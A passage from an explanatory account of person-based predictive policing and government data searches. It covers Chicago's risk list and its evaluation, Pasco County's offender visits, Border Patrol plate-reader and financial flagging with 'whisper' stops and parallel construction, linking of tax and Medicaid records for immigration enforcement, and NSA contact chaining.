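District commanders received the names as "persons of interest", with almost no instructions. In seven districts, officers went to listed people's homes or other known addresses. In ten, they made contact if they happened to notice a listed person, and the other five did both. The evaluators also watched 48 presentations at the department's crime-statistics meetings, and in more than two-thirds of them nobody mentioned the list. In one district, the commander or a deputy visited listed people or their families to warn them of the danger they were in, along with someone from a charity that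 found services for former offenders. Those visits reached fewer than 5 percent of the people on the list.

### Whether the first list saved anyone

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated the list for RAND, a research institute that the police department had hired. The department refused to choose names at random, which would have given the cleanest test. But because of the quotas and the staff review, some people left off the list had scores as high as people on it. The evaluators started with 17,754 unlisted people who had at least one link to a homicide victim. They gave the most weight to those who most resembled the listed people in age, race, arrest record, police contacts and score. This left a comparison group equivalent to 273 people. The listed group's average score was still higher, 269 against 209, so the evaluators adjusted for that as well.

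Monthly homicides across the city were about four lower after the list came out. The evaluators then repeated the comparison as if the list had started in each of the six months before its real introduction. They found a larger drop every time, so the decline had begun before the list existed.

The table shows how listed people fared over the next year relative to the comparison group, where 1 means no difference. A contact card is the record an officer fills in after stopping or talking to someone.

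| Outcome | Listed people relative to comparison group | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | No |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | No |
| Arrest for murder | 1.57 | No |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | Yes |
| At least one contact card | 1.48 | Yes |
| Any arrest | 1.22 | No |

The result for murder victims is weak evidence that the list failed, because only three listed people died by homicide that year. The margin of error runs from a cut in risk of about 70 percent to almost a fourfold increase, so a list that had halved its members' risk could easily have produced the same figures. The number of victims who were not on the list is stronger evidence. There were 402 of them that year, so even perfect protection for all 426 listed people would have saved only three more lives.

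The rise in shooting arrests is also fragile, since only nine people on the list were arrested for shootings, compared with five in the comparison group. Chicago police told the evaluators that they used the list to look for suspects after a shooting. Saunders and colleagues thought this was the most likely explanation for the rise, because the extra stops did not account for the extra arrests. They suggested that the programme may have improved justice by identifying more perpetrators.

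That depends on whether the arrests were sound. *Patrolling the Future* (2020), an undergraduate thesis at Duke University, compared people who were eligible for the pilot list with similar people who were not. The eligible group was 2.07 times as likely to be found not guilty of all charges, which suggests that police attention led to weaker cases. However, the result came mainly from people with earlier drug arrests, so it does not show that the nine shooting arrests were mistakes.

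### From 426 names to 400,000 scores

By the time RAND published its evaluation of Version 1, the department was using Version 5, which was quite different. Version 5 estimated the chance that someone would be the victim or the offender in a shooting over the next 18 months. It used the person's age at the latest arrest; arrests for violence, weapons and drugs; gang affiliation; any recent trend in criminal activity; and the number of times the person had been shot or assaulted. It scored everyone Chicago police had arrested in the previous four years, whatever the offence. That was 399,412 people in July 2018, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Version 6 replaced scores with risk tiers and covered 313,513 people by March 2019.

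The predictions may have become fairly good for the people ranked highest. The model's developers reported that 29 percent of the top 400 were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That is about five wrong names for every two right ones, compared with thousands of innocent people per plotter in the base-rate example. But the inspector general found that neither the department nor RAND had evaluated Versions 2 to 5.

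Officers saw outdated scores because the department did not update them between August 2016 and January 2019. A man who had stayed out of trouble for two years kept his old score, and someone first arrested in 2017 had none. Some records lacked the person's age at latest arrest, which mattered because being younger raised the score, and others showed criminal activity after the person's death.

Commanders often misunderstood what a score meant. One guessed that about 95 percent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, and a district intelligence officer thought all of them were gang members. In the department's own data, the figure was 16.3 percent.

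The county sheriff had access to the scores under a 2015 agreement, and the police sometimes sent them to prosecutors, although some of the department's senior staff told the inspector general that no outside agency could see them. From March 2015 officers also wrote the scores into arrest reports. A district commander could use a high score as one of ten possible criteria for a programme that sought tougher prosecution of repeat offenders. Someone who received an official warning visit because of a score could face harsher charges after a later arrest, even if no court had ever convicted them. This was a severe case of function creep. The model was first used to estimate who might be murdered, and being shot raised a person's score, but a high score had become a reason to press for a longer sentence.

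The inspector general objected in particular that the models counted arrests regardless of how the case ended. People acquitted in court kept the points. KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* reports that the *Chicago Sun-Times*, after a long legal fight to obtain a version of the list, found people on it who had never been charged with a violent crime or illegal gun possession.

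The department closed the programme on November 1, 2019, after spending years and $3.8 million in federal grants on it. It had no plan for running the model once the grants ended, and the university researchers had not yet handed over the algorithm when the department decided to stop.

### How arrests can feed the score

Critics of these lists worry that acting on a prediction can create the evidence for it. Suppose a list ranks people partly by their arrests, and officers pay more attention to those at the top. The officers will then arrest those people more often for offences that are discovered only by stopping someone, such as carrying drugs. Those arrests raise their scores, so officers return to them when the next list comes out.

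Adam and Ben are invented neighbours who carry drugs equally often. By chance, police have arrested Adam twice and Ben once, and each man's score is his number of arrests. Officers stop the two men a total of 30 times a year, and one stop in ten ends in an arrest, whichever man they stop. The table compares two ways of dividing the stops.

| | Stops in proportion to score: Adam / Ben | All stops go to the higher score: Adam / Ben |
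|---|---|---|
| Score at the start | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 |
| After one year | 4 / 2 | 5 / 1 |
| After two years | 6 / 3 | 8 / 1 |
| After three years | 8 / 4 | 11 / 1 |

Under the proportional rule, the gap widens from one arrest to four, but Adam still looks exactly twice as risky as Ben, and new data never corrects the original accident. Under the other rule, which is closer to how a short list works, Adam comes to look like a career criminal and Ben seems to have reformed. An analyst could expose the mistake by dividing arrests by stops, which gives one in ten for both men, but only if the department records the stops that found nothing. The loop is weaker for crimes that come to light without police attention. A gunshot victim usually ends up in hospital whether or not officers are watching the street, although police attention can still affect whom they arrest for the shooting.

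The Los Angeles police department's Operation LASER scored "chronic offenders" by giving five points each for a violent crime, gang affiliation, an earlier arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation. Too many people qualified, so the department added one point for every police contact. Officers were told to seek out the highest scorers and stop them, and each stop added a point, even if the person had done nothing. Sarah Brayne, a sociologist who did fieldwork with the department, described this at a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025). The programme ended after an inspector general's audit in 2019, which found that some people on the list had no points. The scoring rule created a feedback loop, because stops raised the scores that led to more stops, but nobody appears to have measured how far this inflated people's scores.

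The evidence for a feedback loop, in which listing people leads to arrests that raise their scores, is patchier in Chicago. The evaluation found that listing someone led to more police contact, but the overall rise in arrests was small enough to be chance. In the first version of the list, an extra arrest raised a person's score only if someone arrested with them, or someone arrested with that co-arrestee, later became a homicide victim. Later versions counted some arrests directly, but the department did not update the scores for almost two and a half years, which made them unreliable and also meant that new arrests could not raise them.

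Simulations suggest that this kind of feedback is common but not inevitable. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used real crime data from Baltimore to test systems that predict where crime will happen. Racial bias in police attention grew in most scenarios, but it sometimes subsided temporarily when the pattern of reported crime shifted. An earlier theoretical study, which simulated one officer moving between two neighbourhoods, found that the bias grew constantly. Neither study modelled lists of people.

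### Pasco County and the British homicide study

Chris Nocco became sheriff of Pasco County, Florida, in 2011 and promised to stop crime before it happened. *Targeted*, an investigation for the *Tampa Bay Times* (McGrory and Bedi, 2020), found that his office scored people for each arrest, even when prosecutors had dropped the charges, and for merely being a suspect. People who appeared in five or more police reports, even as witnesses or victims, got higher scores. Every three months a computer produced a pool of candidates, from which analysts chose about 100 "prolific offenders".

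The sheriff's office put almost 1,000 people on its lists in five years, at least one in ten of them under 18, and deputies made more than 12,500 visits to check on them. They visited Rio Wojtecki, a 15-year-old whose only charges were for stealing motorised bicycles, at least 21 times in about five months, although he already had a probation officer. They fined one teenager's mother $2,500 for keeping five chickens in her backyard. A former corporal told the reporters that his captain wanted the visits to be aggressive enough to make people move away.

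The sheriff's office replied that objective data reduced bias, and the reporters did not find that the office targeted people disproportionately by race. Two parents were grateful for the visits. The office also cited falling burglaries, thefts and car thefts, but property crime fell by a similar amount in the seven largest police jurisdictions nearby, and violent crime rose only in Pasco. *Person-Based Predictive Policing*, a set of slides by Hollywood, gives a milder account, citing a federally sponsored assessment that found little further police action against listed people on average. Both accounts may be right, since the average can be low even when a few families are visited week after week.

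Dalanea Taylor, whom the office had listed, and three parents of listed people sued the sheriff in 2021. In August 2024 a federal judge held that the written policies were not unconstitutional on their face, but left for trial whether deputies had violated the four plaintiffs' rights in practice. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2024) records that checks on prolific offenders fell from 229 in 2021 to two in 2022. In January 2023 the office started a new programme for "focused offenders", which uses no objective scoring and allows only non-random checks.

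The two sides settled that December for $105,000. Their *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) acknowledges that some visits, including visits at night, went beyond the "implied license" that lets anyone knock on a stranger's door. It also acknowledges interference with family life and liberty. The sheriff promised never to return to a substantially similar programme, and the court kept the power to enforce the agreement. The agreement concedes the facts but states that the sheriff denies liability, although the plaintiffs' lawyers announced that he had admitted violating the Constitution (Wilson 2024, *Case Closed*). His office called the settlement "strictly a financial decision" in a statement (FOX 13, *Pasco Sheriff's Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*). Nocco has since resigned, and Florida's governor appointed Jeff Harrington to replace him in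 November 2026 (Stones 2026, *Pasco sheriff leadership*). Because the plaintiffs sued Nocco in his official capacity, the promise should bind his successor too.

Britain's Ministry of Justice has pursued a narrower idea, studying whether police records would improve the tools that probation staff use to judge the risk of serious violence. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, published documents about the study in April 2025. Officials had first called it the Homicide Prediction Project and later renamed it Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment. The ministry said the work was for research only and covered people with at least one conviction, and it promised to publish a report. Statewatch objected that an agreement with Greater Manchester Police also covered the age at which someone first appeared as a victim, and markers for mental health, addiction and self-harm. If, as the ministry said,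 nobody was acting on the predictions, the study cannot show what police would do with them. Probation officers have to judge the risk posed by people they already supervise, with or without a model, whereas Pasco's deputies had no such need to visit Taylor after she had left prison and stopped offending.

### What a list could do

Violence in Chicago was heavily concentrated. The roughly 18,000 people linked to a homicide victim through arrests made up less than 1 percent of residents, but 67 of the 405 people killed in the pilot year came from this group, about 25 times as many as its size would predict. Even an agency with no interest in arrests would want to know who they were. The pilot's ranking added less information. People on its list were killed at about twice the rate of linked people who were not on it, but only three listed people were killed, so the difference could be due to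 chance.

Police have always made predictions about people, usually from memory. Scott Mourtgos of the Salt Lake City police asked the National Academies workshop whether the public would rather have predictions "in people's heads" or an algorithm that others can examine. In Philadelphia, Jerry Ratcliffe and George Kikuchi found that an algorithm identified people at high risk of causing serious harm significantly better than officers on a gun violence task force or police analysts did. Outsiders can also audit scores in a way they can't audit an officer's hunches. Chicago learned from such an audit that its scores were out of date.

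The most promising use of a list is probably focused deterrence. Police, service providers and local residents together approach the few people at highest risk, offer help, explain that the violence must stop, and keep targeted enforcement as a last resort. Thomas Abt, who reviewed the research for the workshop, reported that 19 of 24 tests found noteworthy reductions in crime. None of the 24 was a randomised trial, and the partners usually choose people through police and community knowledge of serious violence, without a predictive algorithm. The results are therefore better evidence for concentrating on a few people than for scoring 400,000. Chicago's pilot barely tried this approach, so its failure is weak evidence about whether a list could be used to direct help.

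Help and enforcement also require different lists. The people most likely to be shot are not always dangerous to others, and Chicago's score did not separate the two groups. The score could cover a driver arrested for speeding but left out gunshot victims whom police had never arrested, because the department identified people by a number that it assigned only after an arrest and fingerprinting.

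By 2024 Hollywood put police use of person-based prediction at "near zero", and the European Union has banned some forms of it. Hollywood thinks the forecasts were too weak and general to tell officers what to do, and that the programmes frightened the public because they seemed to punish people for things they had not done. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor, called the Chicago and Los Angeles programmes failures in both design and practice, but still saw value in identifying people at risk. He suggested giving that work, and the money for it, to community organisations that people trust more than the police. To find the same people, though, those organisations would need the arrest records or a list drawn from them, so more people would see who had been identified.

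## What happens when agencies search travel, bank and government records for suspicion?

Police in Chicago and Pasco County mostly ranked people they had already arrested or written up. Other American programmes search the records of people with no police history, looking for journeys, payments or files that seem suspicious, and then send an officer to find the people identified. The US Border Patrol runs the best documented of these programmes. It polices the land borders between official crossings and is part of Customs and Border Protection (CBP), an agency of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

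### How a journey becomes a traffic stop

For years the Border Patrol tried to keep any mention of this programme out of court papers and police reports. Tau and Burke (2025) reconstructed it in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, an Associated Press investigation based on interviews with eight former officials and thousands of pages of government and court documents.

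The Border Patrol's monitoring starts with roadside cameras that record the plate and location of each passing car. The agency hides many of its cameras in the barrels and drums that mark roadworks. One near Phoenix was more than 120 miles from the Mexican border. The agency also uses plate readers that belong to the Drug Enforcement Administration and readers that local police buy with federal grants. For a time it could search at least 1,600 more in 22 states through Flock Safety, a company that sells them. Officials said in 2017 that Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, would remove its hidden cameras once an investigation ended, but some have become permanent.

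Part of the system runs an ordinary subject-based search, comparing plates with lists of vehicles that the authorities already want. The rest is pattern-based. The agency uses the stored readings to work out what it calls "patterns of life", and an algorithm flags vehicles with abnormal routes for an agent to examine. Agents have treated short trips to the border region, backcountry roads and rental cars as suspicious, and have looked for drivers who seem to avoid checkpoints. Tau and Burke could not find out how the algorithm defines a quick turnaround or an odd route. The Border Patrol has past cases to learn from, unlike the planners of Total Information Awareness, but people with relatives or customers near the border also make short trips there.

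An agent who finds a flag convincing can pass it to a local police officer or sheriff's deputy, in Texas sometimes through a WhatsApp group. The officer finds the car and looks for a traffic offence, such as speeding, failing to signal or hanging an air freshener where it blocks the view. Officers call these "whisper" or "wall" stops because they hide the federal tip from the driver. Joel Babb, a deputy in Bexar County, Texas, testified that under the state's traffic code "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for". In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that an officer who has seen a real traffic violation may stop the car whatever else he hopes to find.

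### Two searches that found nothing

In February 2025 Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo was driving a truck of parcels from immigrant communities in South Carolina to the border city of Brownsville, Texas. A police officer in Kingsville, about 100 miles from the border, pulled him over for doing 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. The Border Patrol had requested the stop and said the truck could contain contraband. Gutierrez Lugo agreed to a search, and the officers found no contraband. The Kingsville officer arrested him anyway, on suspicion of money laundering, because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. Gutierrez Lugo's supervisor said the money came from customers who were used to paying in cash. Prosecutors never charged him and eventually dropped their attempt to seize the money, the truck and the trailer. The owner of the trucking company estimated he had spent $20,000 on legal fees.

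In March 2022, Alek Schott of Houston made an overnight business trip to Carrizo Springs, Texas. Federal agents knew his route, that he had slept at a hotel about 80 miles from the border, and that he had met a female colleague there in the morning. Deputy Babb stopped him on the way home, saying he had drifted onto the shoulder. Schott refused a search, so deputies brought a drug-sniffing dog, which alerted. They held him for more than an hour, searched the truck and found nothing, which Babb said happens "nine times out of 10."

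Footage from Schott's dashboard camera indicated that he had never left his lane. In June 2023 the Institute for Justice (2023), a libertarian law firm, announced a lawsuit on his behalf. On September 28, 2026, a federal jury took three hours to find Bexar County liable and awarded him $76, according to *Federal Jury Shatters Texas Sheriff’s Illegal AI Spying Scheme* (2026), an article on the conservative news site Townhall. Babb said that the tip had come from a man he knew only as "Kiki", who he believed worked at a federal intelligence centre in Laredo, so Babb could not judge how good the tip was.

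Schott's lawyers announced the result in the Institute for Justice's *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff’s Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (2026), a title that goes further than the verdict. Putman (2026) wrote for a police audience in *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* that the case centred on evidence that the traffic violation never happened and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom. The jury did not have to decide whether the cameras or the algorithm were lawful. Gutierrez Lugo, whom the officer clocked at five miles an hour over the limit, could not have argued that there was no violation. As of late October 2026, the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which logs changes in federal immigration practice, listed no court action against the Border Patrol programme itself.

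CBP told Tau and Burke that it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, under "a stringent, multi-layered policy framework". It said national security prevents it from describing particular operations. A former Border Patrol official gave a better defence, saying that agents had always developed hunches about which vehicles and roads smugglers used, then found a traffic offence and questioned the driver. The official said the cameras let agents do the same thing with more information.

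Nobody outside the agency can say how often the flags are right. A former agent who worked on the programme in California claimed an 85 percent success rate in finding contraband once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official in another sector knew of no successful seizure based on plate patterns alone. Schott's lawyers took Babb's remark to mean that most of the sheriff's searches find nothing.

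The flags would still have some value if only one flagged car in ten carried contraband. Suppose that one car in 1,000 on a highway carries it. A flag that is right one time in ten raises the odds from 1:999 to 1:9, a factor of 111. To be right 85 percent of the time, it would have to raise them by a factor of about 5,700. A route alone is unlikely to do that, so the former agent's figure probably depends a lot on which cars he chose to pursue. The Border Patrol could settle the matter by recording the outcome of every stop it requests, including those that find nothing. It has not published such a record.

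### Kyle Olson and the financial flag

The Border Patrol also has teams that analyse people's financial activity along with other data and pass what they find to local police. Cox (2026) revealed the existence of these Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams in *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits*, a report for the news site 404 Media. He identified one team in the Spokane sector, on the Canadian border, and one in the Laredo sector, on the Mexican border. CBP has 20 sectors and would not tell him whether the others have teams.

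His main case is the stop of Kyle Olson, who works on a licensed cannabis farm in California. In May 2026 Olson was driving home to Wisconsin with his dog, some marijuana and some hash oil. Matthew Phelps, an analyst on the Spokane team, had searched what he called "law enforcement-sensitive databases" and found "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". According to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*, Phelps also reviewed Olson's arrest and criminal history. He passed the information to Sergeant James Beck of the Montana Highway Patrol.

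At about 9:30 one night Olson drove past Beck on Interstate 90. Beck noted that a tinted cover and a luggage holder partly obscured the number plate, pulled Olson over and told him the plate was the reason for the stop. The officers ordered him out of the car, tested his blood and charged him with driving under the influence. The authorities later added a charge of possessing marijuana with intent to distribute. Press reports in September 2026 did not establish the outcome of either charge.

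Olson learned about the financial search only because prosecutors had to hand over evidence to his defence, including a document Phelps had written. Beck had also recorded the tip, writing that Phelps had identified a vehicle with "indicators of possible narcotics trafficking" (quoted in Uncovered Investigates, *The Highway Tip Sheet*, 2026).

Olson was carrying drugs, and transporting marijuana across state lines is a federal crime even when the farm that grew it has a state licence. But we can't tell from one success how many other drivers the teams have flagged, or how much the financial data contributed, because Phelps also used the criminal history. A program or an analyst might also mistake earnings from a legal cannabis farm for drug money. If so, the search would tend to pick out people who work in a trade their own state permits.

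The published evidence does not show what the financial data were. Techdirt's *DHS Feeding Citizens' Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units* (2026), a critical commentary, infers that the government collects bank records in bulk and runs them through an algorithm. Phelps's document shows only that an analyst found information about one man's finances in a restricted system, which the analyst could have done without access to everyone's bank statements. American banks must send the Treasury reports of large cash transactions and of activity they consider suspicious. The trade site CeFPro Connect describes a Treasury operation near the border that analysed more than a million currency transactions and 87,000 suspicious activity reports. Nothing public connects this to the Border Patrol teams, but the operation shows that the government already holds roughly the kind of financial data the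 analyst could have used.

CBP declined to tell Cox what financial activity it monitors or whether it obtains warrants, saying that disclosure "could compromise law enforcement operations and investigations". The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues in *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* that this silence raises significant concerns that the agency is breaking privacy law. The refusal gives Congress a reason to ask, but it is not evidence of a violation. The Supreme Court's third-party doctrine gives bank records little constitutional protection, so CBP may not have needed a warrant. The ACLU of Maine, which opposes the traffic stops, concedes that "we know little about how the government singles people out".

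### Parallel construction

Telling a driver about his number plate but not his bank records is a mild form of parallel construction, which means creating a second account of how a case began to hide the real one. The practice came to public attention in 2013, when Reuters reported on the DEA's Special Operations Division. According to Gizmodo's account of that report, the division passed intelligence from sources including the NSA to ordinary law enforcement agencies. It told agents to hide where the information came from and "recreate" an investigative trail, so that the case would seem to have begun with normal police work.

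An officer who stops a car for a broken tail light while hoping to find drugs is using a pretext, which *Whren* permits. Parallel construction also conceals what prompted the suspicion, and this limits what a court can examine. A defendant in the United States can ask a judge to exclude evidence that the police obtained illegally, and the judge will hold a hearing on how the search came about. If the officer's report begins with a stop for an obstructed plate, the hearing will be about that stop. The defence will not ask how an agency got the driver's financial data, how often the agency's flags are wrong or whether an analyst picked him for his surname, because it has no reason to suspect that he was flagged. The prosecutor may not know about the flag either.

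Tau and Burke found several signs that the Border Patrol and its partners work this way. Former officials said the agency had even proposed dropping charges rather than reveal where its hidden cameras were and how it used them. Babb testified that he typically writes "subsequent to prior knowledge" in his reports, which acknowledges a tip without naming its source. He had also deleted the WhatsApp group from his phone, and Schott's lawyers recovered only some of the messages.

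Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Cox that the Border Patrol seemed to be using parallel construction in Olson's case, and that "genuine probable cause cannot be synthetically generated". He is right that Olson heard only part of the explanation at the roadside. But Beck wrote the tip down and the defence received Phelps's document, so Olson's lawyer can challenge the flag in court. Cases in which the concealment worked would look like any other traffic stop, so nobody can count them.

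Police have a legitimate interest in some secrecy. Smugglers who knew which roads had cameras would take other roads, and a named informant might be killed. Under *Roviaro v. United States* (1957), the government may normally withhold an informant's name, but if the defence needs it for a fair trial, a judge can order the government to disclose it or drop the case. Judges could treat a database flag the same way, examining it in private where necessary. This would keep camera locations secret and let someone outside the agency check the flag, but it works only if the officer tells the judge that the flag existed.

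### Can an algorithm's flag count towards reasonable suspicion?

An officer who has seen a traffic violation doesn't need the flag to justify the stop. The flag becomes legally important if there was no violation, or if the officer wants to hold the driver longer than it takes to write a ticket. In *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that police may not prolong a traffic stop to wait for a drug dog unless they have reasonable suspicion, meaning specific, explainable grounds. In a case like Schott's, much depends on whether a suspicious route would have been enough to meet that standard.

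Existing law gives the police a good argument that an algorithm's prediction can at least contribute to reasonable suspicion. Barrett's *Reasonably Suspicious Algorithms*, a law review article on predictive policing at the border, compares such predictions with things officers may already rely on, such as informants' tips, profiles and an area's reputation for crime. In *United States v. Brignoni-Ponce* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed the Border Patrol to consider how close a car is to the border and the usual traffic on the road. In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), it upheld the airport stop of a man who had paid cash for his tickets and flown from Honolulu to Miami for only two days. The Court held that these facts were no less useful as evidence because they fitted the government's profile of a drug courier. The Border Patrol's searches look for similar facts, such as quick return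 trips and unusual payments.

An algorithm might also be fairer than an agent. *Brignoni-Ponce* allowed agents to count a driver's Mexican appearance as one relevant factor, but not as enough by itself to justify a stop. A program that scored only routes and times would leave appearance out, and an auditor could check whether it flagged some groups more than others. Barrett thinks well-designed systems could reduce discrimination, which is one reason she opposes a complete ban.

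Yet Barrett expects algorithms to weaken the standard in practice. Officers and judges may treat a computer's output as neutral and interchangeable with older kinds of evidence, even when it rests on biased or faulty data. Reasonable suspicion is already very elastic near the border. She cites a dissenting judge who observed that courts had counted both a dirty, muddy car and a "squeaky-clean" one as suspicious. An algorithm that combines many weak signs could make almost any journey look unusual somehow. In *Reid v. Georgia* (1980), the Supreme Court rejected a stop based mainly on a courier profile, because the traits described a very large group of presumably innocent travellers.

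The two views are closer than they look, because the Court in *Sokolow* relied on the facts behind the profile. If an agent can testify that Schott drove from Houston to Carrizo Springs, slept there and drove back, a judge can weigh those facts, which amount to little more than a business trip. If the agent can say only that the system flagged the truck, the judge can weigh only how often the system has been right. Courts already accept unexplained alerts from drug dogs. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013) the Supreme Court held that a dog's alert can justify a search if the dog has performed well in controlled tests, which defendants may challenge. A plate-reading algorithm could qualify on the same terms, but the Border Patrol would have to disclose the algorithm's error rates, which it has not done.

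Barrett doubts that courts will solve this alone, because they defer heavily to the government at the border, and she recommends that Congress set limits by statute. Andrew Ferguson told Tau and Burke that courts have begun to recognise that surveillance of everyone, everywhere, might be unconstitutional. Other judges still see plate readers as ordinary observation of a public road, including a California judge who dismissed a suit against the San Jose police (*Judge Upholds Calif. City's Use of Police License Plate Reader Data*, 2026).

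### Tax, health and Social Security records in immigration enforcement

Since 2025 the US government has also been linking records that separate agencies collected for their own purposes, so that immigration officers can use them. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove the "information silos" between their databases. Linking the records comes close to creating the central data bank that Congress rejected in the 1960s, but it doesn't require a new building or a single file.

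The government has a strong argument for some of these searches. If an immigration judge has ordered someone to leave the country, that person has already had a chance to contest it, and looking up an address is less intrusive than questioning strangers in the street. The main objection is that people gave the information on other terms. They file tax returns and enrol in health programmes partly because the agencies have promised confidentiality.

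Federal law keeps tax records confidential but lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) give certain details to officers investigating non-tax crimes. In April 2025 the IRS agreed to share information under this exception with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country. ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied about 47,000, or under 4%. In November Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, in Washington, blocked further sharing under the policy because she found it probably unlawful. In February 2026 an appeals court in Washington declined to block the agreement in a separate case brought by immigrant groups.

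The health records came from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. In June 2025 federal health officials gave DHS data on enrollees in several states, including California. Twenty states sued, and in August Judge Vince Chhabria, in San Francisco, barred the use of their data for immigration enforcement because the government had not properly explained why it had changed its policy. In December he allowed ICE to receive basic details such as addresses, birth dates and immigration status, but not medical information. Like the tax rulings, both decisions were preliminary.

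ICE uses software from Palantir, a data-analysis company, to search and organise its records. In 2025 it gave Palantir a $30 million contract for a system called ImmigrationOS. The contract papers describe a tool for choosing whom to arrest first, tracking people who leave voluntarily and following each case through to deportation. In January 2026 404 Media reported on another Palantir tool, ELITE, which shows possible targets on a map, opens a file on each one and scores how likely an address is to be current. ELITE's sources include addresses from the federal health department. The score is a sensible precaution, since an old address can send armed officers to a stranger's door, but its value depends on how often agents find the right person at the addresses it rates as likely to be current.

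The contract papers support describing ImmigrationOS as a system for finding and deporting people whom ICE wants to remove. Some critics infer much more, and Gadget Review's *This DHS AI Assigns You a “Threat Score”* describes it as building real-time profiles of anyone who drives on American roads. Palantir denies that it is building a master database of Americans and says that its customers control their own data. That answers the charge against the company, but an agency that controls linked records can still decide later to search them for something else.

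This has already happened with DHS's Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements system (SAVE), which was originally used to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. In 2025 DHS added Social Security data on millions of Americans, then announced it would add state driver's licence records, according to the Texas Tribune. The administration says the pooled data will help it find noncitizens on voter rolls, enforce immigration law and expose benefit fraud. In June 2026 a court blocked the use of SAVE to look for noncitizen voters (Nissenbaum, 2026, *Ruling that blocks Trump use of system to hunt noncitizen voters*), but the order did not stop the investigations already under way.

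## What did the Snowden documents show about the capacity to monitor everyone?

On June 5, 2013, the *Guardian* revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting the phone records of millions of Verizon customers every day. Its source was Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor who had copied classified documents. Within days, reporters described a second programme, which gathered the content of foreigners' emails and calls with the help of American companies. The government then confirmed both programmes.

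The NSA began collecting Americans' phone records in late 2001, on President George W. Bush's secret order, before the public argument about Total Information Awareness began. When Congress cut off Poindexter's research in 2003, the agency had been gathering the records for nearly two years.

### What the NSA collected, and under which law

The fullest public account of the NSA's phone records programme is the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews how counterterrorism programmes affect privacy. The Board's members had access to classified files. Phone companies sent the NSA new records every day, mostly of calls within the United States, including local ones. The records were metadata, which meant they gave the numbers on each end and the date, time and length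 of the call, but not what anyone said. They did not include names, though the government could find those with a directory or a subpoena. At the NSA's request, the companies removed the data showing which mobile phone mast a caller had used. The NSA kept the records for five years.

This was bulk collection, in which the agency gathered the records of very many people, most of them suspected of nothing, to search later. It did not cover everyone. At least one company was required to supply only part of its records, and officials told the *Washington Post* in February 2014 that the NSA was getting less than 30 percent of American call data because it had not kept up with the growth of mobile phones. The agency's stated aim was still "comprehensive" analysis across phone companies.

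The legal basis for the phone programme changed in May 2006, when the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court agreed that Section 215 of the Patriot Act covered it. Section 215 let the FBI ask the court for orders to obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The court, which sits in secret and normally hears only the government's lawyers, renewed the orders about every 90 days. The government argued that the whole collection was relevant because analysts could not know in advance which calls would link one suspect to another.

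Three of the Board's five members rejected that reasoning. They pointed out that the records had no connection to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them, and that if all calls are "relevant", the word sets no limit. The statute also allowed only the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain records. The other two members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, did not join this finding. Cook thought the government's reading was reasonable and noted that at least 15 federal judges had authorised the programme.

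### How contact chaining works

Analysts searched the records by contact chaining, which starts from one phone number, called the seed, and follows its calls outward. One of 22 designated officials first had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the seed was associated with a listed terrorist group. The software then returned every number that had been in contact with the seed, every number in contact with those, and one more layer beyond that. The NSA called each layer a "hop".

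The search was subject-based because it began with a specific number, and the NSA told the court that it ran no pattern-based searches. The Board gave an example of what the extra steps could add. Suspect A calls B, whose calls look ordinary, so an investigator working from A's phone bill would have no reason to ask for B's records. But B also calls C, whom the agency already suspects, and the second step shows the link between A and C immediately.

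The number of people reached grows very quickly. The Board assumed that each phone number had 75 contacts over five years, all new to the search.

| Steps from the seed | Calculation | Phone numbers reached at that step |
|---|---|---|
| One | 75 | 75 |
| Two | 75 × 75 | 5,625 |
| Three | 75 × 75 × 75 | 421,875 |

An analyst could see the complete calling records of the 5,625 numbers at the second step, and those records included the 421,875 numbers at the third. The NSA used slightly fewer than 300 seeds in 2012. With 300 seeds, the searches would return the complete records of about 1.7 million numbers (the Board rounds this to 1.5 million), and about 127 million numbers would appear in those records.

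The assumption of 75 new contacts is crude and could be too high or too low. Friends tend to call the same people. If half the contacts at the second and third steps were already in the chain, the third step would reach about 105,000 numbers, not 421,875. Uneven calling habits raise the total. Suppose half of all numbers have 25 contacts and half have 125, which still averages 75. A call is five times as likely to lead to a busy number as to a quiet one, so the contacts an analyst reaches have about 108 contacts each, and the third step reaches about 880,000 numbers. The NSA removed some very busy numbers to limit this problem.

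Either way, being three steps from a suspect means very little. In the earlier example of 1,000 plotters among 200 million adults, a random group of 421,875 adults would contain about two plotters.

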